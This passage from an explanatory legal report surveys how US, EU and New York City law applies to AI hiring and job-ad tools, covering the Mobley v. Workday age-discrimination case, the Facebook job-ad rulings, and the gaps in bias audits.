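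Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from this area. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order that directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not repeal Title VII or the ADEA, so applicants can still sue. It also does not apply to intentional discrimination. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The EEOC could bring the same case today because the company set the age limits itself, which makes the discrimination intentional.

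Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions when it has a discriminatory effect.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment and selection as high-risk, including those that place targeted job ads, filter applications or evaluate candidates (Annex III). This covers candidate search and paid job ads. It probably also covers unpaid lists of recommended jobs, since they too affect who learns about a vacancy, but the Act is less explicit about them. The Act exempts some systems that only do minor or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, so most matching models would not qualify for the exemption.

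The system's developer must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep records and make human oversight possible. An employer that uses the system must assign someone to oversee it and ensure that any input data the employer controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. A posting is input data when a model matches it with CVs. An employer that fills a posting with irrelevant adjectives might therefore breach this duty, although nobody has yet tested that reading in court.

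None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on July 8, moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on July 27, before the old deadline.

A system already on the market by December 2, 2027 has to comply with these duties only if its design later changes significantly, so many existing systems will remain exempt. The recital that explains this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a platform could keep retraining an old model on new job applications without losing the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a recommender for a national employment service, must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

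A recruiter could also paste a posting and some CVs into a general-purpose chatbot. Under draft Commission guidance described by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the high-risk duties would apply to the chatbot's provider unless its documentation, marketing and contracts consistently excluded high-risk uses.

The delay affects only the AI Act. The directives on sex and age discrimination already apply to recruitment, whether a person or a model draws up the list.

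### New York City's audits do not cover age

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring decisions. The auditor must test for differences by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age, so a tool that rejects most people over 50 could still pass every year.

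If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides each share by the highest share. Suppose a tool scores 40 women and 60 men, and 20 of the women and 30 of the men score above the median. Both shares are 50%, so the ratio is 1. But the top 20 people could all be men, and a recruiter might never look further down the list. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

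The city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job. The audits don't cover job recommendation or searches of a CV database, because these affect people before they apply. If a posting reached few women, the audit would not show it, because the women who never saw the posting would not be in the data.

Enforcement has also been weak. Mills reports that state auditors called it "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the audits employers had posted. The city agency has promised to adopt most of the state's recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

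### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American lawsuit about AI in hiring concerns the screening of applicants, not the wording of postings. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform and that all of them rejected him.

One of the tools in the case, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the employer's posting and the applicant's materials, then grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If an employer lists a skill that the job doesn't need, the tool could give a suitable applicant a lower grade. But the age claim is about how Workday scores and ranks applicants, and no ruling in the case decides whether any phrase in a posting is lawful.

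Workday argues that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday was an employment agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its software was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, not just applying employers' criteria. On that reasoning, a platform that only applies an employer's filter for five years of experience has a better defense than one that uses its own model to assess who fits.

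In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over could choose to join. At that stage the court considered whether the allegations were plausible and shared by the group, not whether they were true.

Several rulings followed in 2026. HR Dive (2026) reports that on March 6 Lin disagreed with the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits and held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Lin was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the Act covers applicants, even though the agency had by then been told to stop using disparate impact. Bussing cautions in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little, because it only decided which claims could continue.

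On June 22 Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under that law, so the applicants don't first have to prove that an employer broke the law. The same order allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability. Applicants could similarly argue that it uses graduation years as a proxy for age. In July Lin refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal of the March ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

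No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on November 10 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It also argues that the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That similarity is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications fail at any employer and a real effect could be hard to see. Lin will hear the motion on March 9, 2027, together with a request to let applicants sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability.

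Employers can be liable too. Mills reports that since October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred them from citing an AI tool's role as a defense to a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may take an employer's bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

### Rulings on Facebook's job ads

In Europe, two equality bodies have held a platform responsible for who sees an employer's ad. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta discriminated by gender when showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. The campaign group Global Witness had run ads for various jobs without targeting either gender, and Facebook showed ads for stereotypically female jobs mostly to women and those for stereotypically male jobs mostly to men.

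In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, similarly found that Facebook's delivery system indirectly discriminated by sex. It gave Meta three months to report what it would do about this. Meta disagreed with the decision.

Neither body can force Meta to comply, but a court could take their findings into account. The findings show that a platform may be responsible even if the employer chose a neutral audience. They don't cover age, and because they concern differences between jobs, they don't settle whether a platform discriminates when it shows two differently worded ads for the same job to different audiences.

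### Audits without gender or age data

Missing data are already a problem in *Mobley*, where the information Workday handed over contained no ages. Workday now points out that the applicants' expert did not analyze age, although age is the basis of the collective claim. Workday has tested its products for bias, but the court held that attorney-client privilege protects the results, in a ruling reported in June 2026.

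Workday says its technology considers only qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). That would help against a claim of direct discrimination, but it doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact, since proxies for age can still put older people at a disadvantage.

A platform may avoid collecting these data to protect candidates, as Jobindex did, or because it fears that an unfavorable test result will become evidence against it. In New York City, auditors must report how many people they left out because their sex or race was unknown, and the city's guidance bars them from guessing the missing data from names.

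Under ordinary EU data protection rules, a platform can process gender and age data to detect bias if it has a legal basis and collects no more than is necessary. Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity and health but not gender or age. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets more companies process these categories to detect bias, under strict conditions.

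Asking people to volunteer their age solves only part of the problem, because the audit leaves out anyone who doesn't state it. Suppose 100 older people apply through a platform and 60 state their age. The platform selects 12 of those 60, or 20%, the same rate as for younger people, so the audit finds that the ratio of the two rates is 1. If the platform selects only 4 of the 40 who didn't state their age, the true rate for older people is 16% and the ratio is 0.8.
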